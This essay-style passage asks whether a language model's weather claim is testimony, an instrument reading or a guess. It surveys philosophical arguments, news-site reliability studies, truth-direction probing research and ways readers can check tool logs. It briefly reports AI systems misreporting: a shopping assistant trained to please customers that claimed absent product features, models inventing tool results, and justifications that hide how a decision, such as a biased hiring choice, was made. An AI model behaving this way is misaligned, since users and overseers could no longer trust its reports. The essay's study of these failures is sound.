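If a model writes "It is raining in Oslo", the sentence could be testimony, meaning that somebody is telling the reader so. It could be more like a thermometer reading, which people trust without supposing that the thermometer means to inform them. Or it could be a guess. Each gives the reader a different kind of reason to rely on the sentence.

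| Taken as | Reason to rely on it | What defeats that reason | Oslo answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | The speaker is in a position to know, means to tell the truth and answers for mistakes | The speaker could not have known or was insincere, or there is no speaker | (b), as the user's word passed on |
| Instrument reading | The output has matched the weather before, in conditions like today's | The tool returned nothing, or the model ignored what it returned | (c) |
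| Guess | Guesses of this kind are right often enough for what is at stake | The answer changes from day to day, or a mistake would be costly | (a) and (d) |

In (b), the reader is often the person who told the model about the rain. If they treat the model's "yes" as independent evidence, they count their own observation twice.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the thermometer as an example of something that carries information. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that it is raining only if rain is certain given that state and the background conditions. On looser definitions, the state only has to make rain more probable. A reader can apply a looser definition to a model's answer about whether it is raining by using Bayes' rule and comparing how often the model answers yes on wet days and on dry ones.

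| How the model came to say yes | Probability of rain, given the "yes" |
|---|---|
| It says yes whatever the weather, as in (a) and (d) | 40% |
| It repeats what the service returned | 93% |
| It repeats the service four times in five, and otherwise says yes regardless | 73% |
| The reader can't tell which of the first two happened, and thinks them equally likely beforehand | 55% |

Taken as a guess, (a) isn't a good one on these figures, because "no" would be right more often. A reader can trust the model's guesses more on questions whose answers rarely change, such as whether Oslo gets snow in January, but the model may answer both kinds of question in the same confident tone.

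### Whether anyone stands behind the sentence

The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that readers should not treat a model's text as anyone's word. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, so others can track how often that person is right, and about what. They can also ask follow-up questions and expect the speaker to keep thinking and correct mistakes. According to the essay, a model's text has no such thinker behind it.

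Readers also need to trace testimony to its origin. In the essay's example, David is deciding whether to ostracise Alice, because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has only one source. A model's answer can combine what thousands of writers said without naming any of them, so readers can't trace its claims this way.

The essay mainly criticizes people who publish a model's text as their own, which its author thinks would be wrong even if models had minds. Parts of the argument are weaker against a chatbot in conversation, because a user can ask it follow-up questions and a model with a search tool can look for new evidence before it replies. People also keep records of how reliable particular models are. But this is closer to testing an instrument than to holding a speaker responsible, since a model loses nothing when its record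 is poor, though the company that built it might.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces text without regard for its truth, which makes the text bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. On this view, even a correct "yes" is worthless as testimony, because its truth had nothing to do with why the model produced it. In a related argument quoted in Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg accepts that a model's sentences are meaningful but denies that they are assertions, because their norm is "plausibility not truth".

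### Plausibility in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, extend this charge to everything a model produces. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links are learned probabilities. The model draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, and in their view nothing inside it distinguishes the two. They argue that adding search tools makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

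A search engine returns a list of documents for people to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that readers can then feel that they know something without having weighed any evidence, a condition they call "epistemia".

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labeled about a third of those unreliable.

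Loru and colleagues then withheld the homepages and supplied only the web addresses. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini only from 0.79 to 0.77. The homepages had added little to the models' stored knowledge of the outlets. A user who asked GPT-4o mini to judge a site from its homepage would have received about as good a judgement if the model had seen only the address.

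Relying on an outlet's reputation is not clearly a failure to evaluate. *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi's own article in Scientific American, lists expectations about a source's history among the things people properly consider. To test whether a model evaluates the text itself, researchers could put a careful newspaper's articles under a notorious site's name and see whether the text or the name determines the rating.

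Loru and colleagues also compared people with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fifty participants and a set of Gemini agents followed the same procedure, ranking criteria, reading a homepage and up to two articles, and giving a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified all the unreliable outlets but rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of those that people had called reliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, Gemini favoured transparency about who owns the site, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while people gave more weight to tone and writing style.

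These results don't fit well with the popular article's report that people considered external facts and past events while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. In the experiment, the people were the ones who relied on style. A reader can't tell from a ranking whether people put accuracy first because they reason about content and the model did so because of learned associations, as Loru and colleagues suggest. The keywords that models gave as reasons for their ratings can't show this either, because those reasons may not be what produced the ratings.

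These objections weaken the claim about models more than the claim about readers. A fluent answer can discourage people from checking it even if the model has represented the facts correctly.

### Taking the answer at face value

Cappelen and Dever start with an everyday use of ChatGPT. When someone asks it for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers correctly. They add that anything that can be relied on to get many questions about a subject right has knowledge of that subject, and that it believes whatever it knows. By further steps of this kind, they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and intentions.

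They offer these connections as good evidence, not definitions. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife reasonably concludes that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be found in the same position. Similarly, they say, the mere possibility of an octopus that answers without understanding does not cancel the evidence from billions of real conversations.

Cappelen and Dever answer the charge that language models produce bullshit by appealing to how the models were trained. People wrote most of the training text while trying to say true things, and training favoured weights that reproduced that text well. Cappelen and Dever conclude that this gave the model the aim of telling the truth, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. When Borg points to fabricated evidence, they answer that people also make things up and reason badly, yet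 nobody concludes that people do not aim at truth.

The training history is less favourable than they suggest. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting fiction and mistakes, and later training can make its claims less accurate, as happened when Liang and colleagues rewarded a shopping assistant for pleasing customers. The comparison with people also gives readers no reason to trust a model's output unchecked, because we accept that careless people aim at truth but still check what they tell us.

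Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a model's inclination to continue a text a certain way might be evidence available to the model itself. A fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, and this sense is trustworthy because long exposure to the language trained it. A model's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" after "the capital of Mongolia is" could be trustworthy for a similar reason. If Mongolia had a different capital, the training text would have been different, and so would the inclination.

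No such explanation works for this afternoon's rain, because the model is just as inclined to give that answer on dry days as on wet ones. Cappelen and Dever connect answering with knowing only when the model's answers on the topic are reliable, and a model without a tool for checking the weather can't answer reliably about today's. So a reader can accept that ChatGPT knows a great deal, and even that it believes it is raining in Oslo, and still have no reason to believe answer (a).

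Goldstein and Levinstein defend a narrower claim, that language models have internal states that meet the conditions for representation set by the main theories. They argue that these states carry information, cause the model's outputs, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Some of their evidence bears on the picture of a random walk. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming poem, it activates candidate rhymes before it writes the line that leads to them. Each token is still drawn from a distribution, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, but here the distribution depends on something like a plan for the end of the line.

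Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for the models to count as having beliefs and desires. Telling someone something is an action, so their case supports treating a model's output as an instrument reading more directly than as testimony. An instrument needs internal states that respond to the right things, but not intentions.

A third reply is that false answers are guesses, which Kalai and colleagues argue most scoring encourages. A student who guesses in an exam picks the answer that seems most likely to be true, so the student is not indifferent to truth but does hide how unsure they are. If models are like this, their answers contain some evidence, but it is hard for the reader to find out how much. This account fits invented birthdays well but fits the shopping assistant badly, because that model often told customers that a product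 had a feature when its own table listed the feature as absent.

### Four standards for a belief

These disputes would be easier to settle if researchers could read what a model takes to be true and compare it with what it writes. With people, one method is to pay them according to how accurate their forecasts are, which gives them a reason to report their real confidence. This doesn't work with a model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for an internal mark that sorts sentences into true and false. They propose four standards, each of which a mark can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

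- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the marks fit together. If "Paris is in France" is marked true, "Paris is not in France" should be marked false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marks when it produces text. If researchers flip the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should give worse advice to someone going out in the rain.

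A probe that meets only one standard, such as accuracy or coherence, may not have found a belief. True statements about settled facts are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so an accurate probe might be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Coherence alone is not enough either, because sentences that are true in some imaginary world are also consistent with one another. The hardest standard to test is whether the model uses what the probe found. A model trying to deceive people would also benefit from accurate beliefs, so researchers need to know what a model is doing before they can say how a belief should affect its output.

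Early probes did not handle negation coherently. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

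Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later proposed an explanation, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests by writing each fact in four forms: true and false, with and without a negation. Let $t_A$ be the average difference in activations between true and false sentences without a negation, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated ones. Then

$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

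where $t_G$ is a general direction for truth and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence contains "not". Suppose, in a model with only two activations, that $t_A = (1, 1)$ and $t_N = (1, -1)$. A probe that scores sentences along $t_A$ separates true from false negated sentences by $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, so it can do no better than chance on them. Adding the two gives $(2, 0)$, which separates both kinds.

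Probes built this way do much better. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it to 200 new statements in each of 15 models. Given one true and one false statement, the probe scored the true one higher 94 to 100% of the time. It did less well under a strict threshold that let only 1% of false statements pass as true, typically recognising half of the true ones.

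*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the early probes may not have been at fault, and that success on negation depends more on which model researchers examine. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models were not exact opposites, so they do not form a single scale, and a low score for truth need not mean a high score for falsehood.

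The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with simple programs that use only a sentence's wording. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where the programs reached 49%, so the probes had detected something more general than word patterns. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements was right 7% of the time on "smaller than" statements in one model, and 55% in a larger one. The 7% score would be expected if the probe had learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

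*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes also work less well when a statement takes several steps to work out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical statements, but failed on lies told to please a user. Training them on all the kinds together largely restored their performance. The initial failure is still a problem because such lies are among the cases where a reader would most want to know what the model had internally marked as true.

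This evidence counts against the popular article's claim that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". Several models have internal directions that separate true statements from false ones, though it is less clear how widely the models use them. Even a perfect probe would not establish whether it is raining in Oslo, because in (a) it might show that the model represents "It is raining in Oslo" as true when the sentence is false.

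### What a reader can check

Most readers will never run a probe, but they can find out whether the model consulted a source. Some apps list the searches a model ran or link to the pages it opened, and developers can read the full record of its tool calls. In the earlier example, a reader who didn't know whether the weather service had returned anything could only put the chance of rain at 55%. If the record shows that the service returned "rain", the chance rises to 93%, and if it shows an empty result, the chance falls to 40%. A note that the model "searched the web" is not enough, because it would be the same in (c) and (d).

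The reader can next check whether the answer follows from the source. The page may be about Oslo, Minnesota, or it may report yesterday's weather or rain forecast for this evening. A link beside a sentence shows that a page exists, but the reader has to open it to see whether it supports the sentence. If the page summarizes another source, the reader is in David's position and should look for Eve.

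Testing whether the answer depends on the source takes more work. A reader can paste the weather report into a new conversation, change "rain" to "dry", and ask the same question. Programs usually choose tokens partly at random, so it helps to repeat each version a few times. If the answer is that it is raining either way, it did not come from the report. In a similar test on a large scale, Loru and colleagues removed the homepages and found that the ratings were almost as accurate.

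This test has limits. Some models treat text pasted into the user's message differently from the same text in a tool result. A model that copies whatever it receives will also pass, so passing doesn't show that the source is right. To check that, the reader needs a second, independent source or direct observation in Oslo.

A model's explanation of how it knows something is weaker evidence than a log of its tool calls, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. After a definite answer about the weather, "I checked a weather service" is a likely continuation whether or not a service returned anything, and models do sometimes invent tool results. If the real result is still in the context, the model may report it accurately. But the context contains no record of which internal states produced the answer, so the model's account of why it gave that answer is partly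 a reconstruction.

Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. The model could base its recommendations on race or gender while justifying them on other grounds. They cite work by Zhou and Joachims showing how easy it is to produce justifications that don't match how a model reached its decision. Asking the model to explain itself more fully would only produce a longer justification, which might not match either.

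The program that runs the tool, not the model, writes a log entry when the call happens, so the entry depends on the call rather than on what would sound plausible afterwards. The log can be incomplete, and it shows what the tool returned but not what the model did with it. If a model ignored a result of "rain" and answered yes from its weights alone, the log would look the same as if it had used the result.
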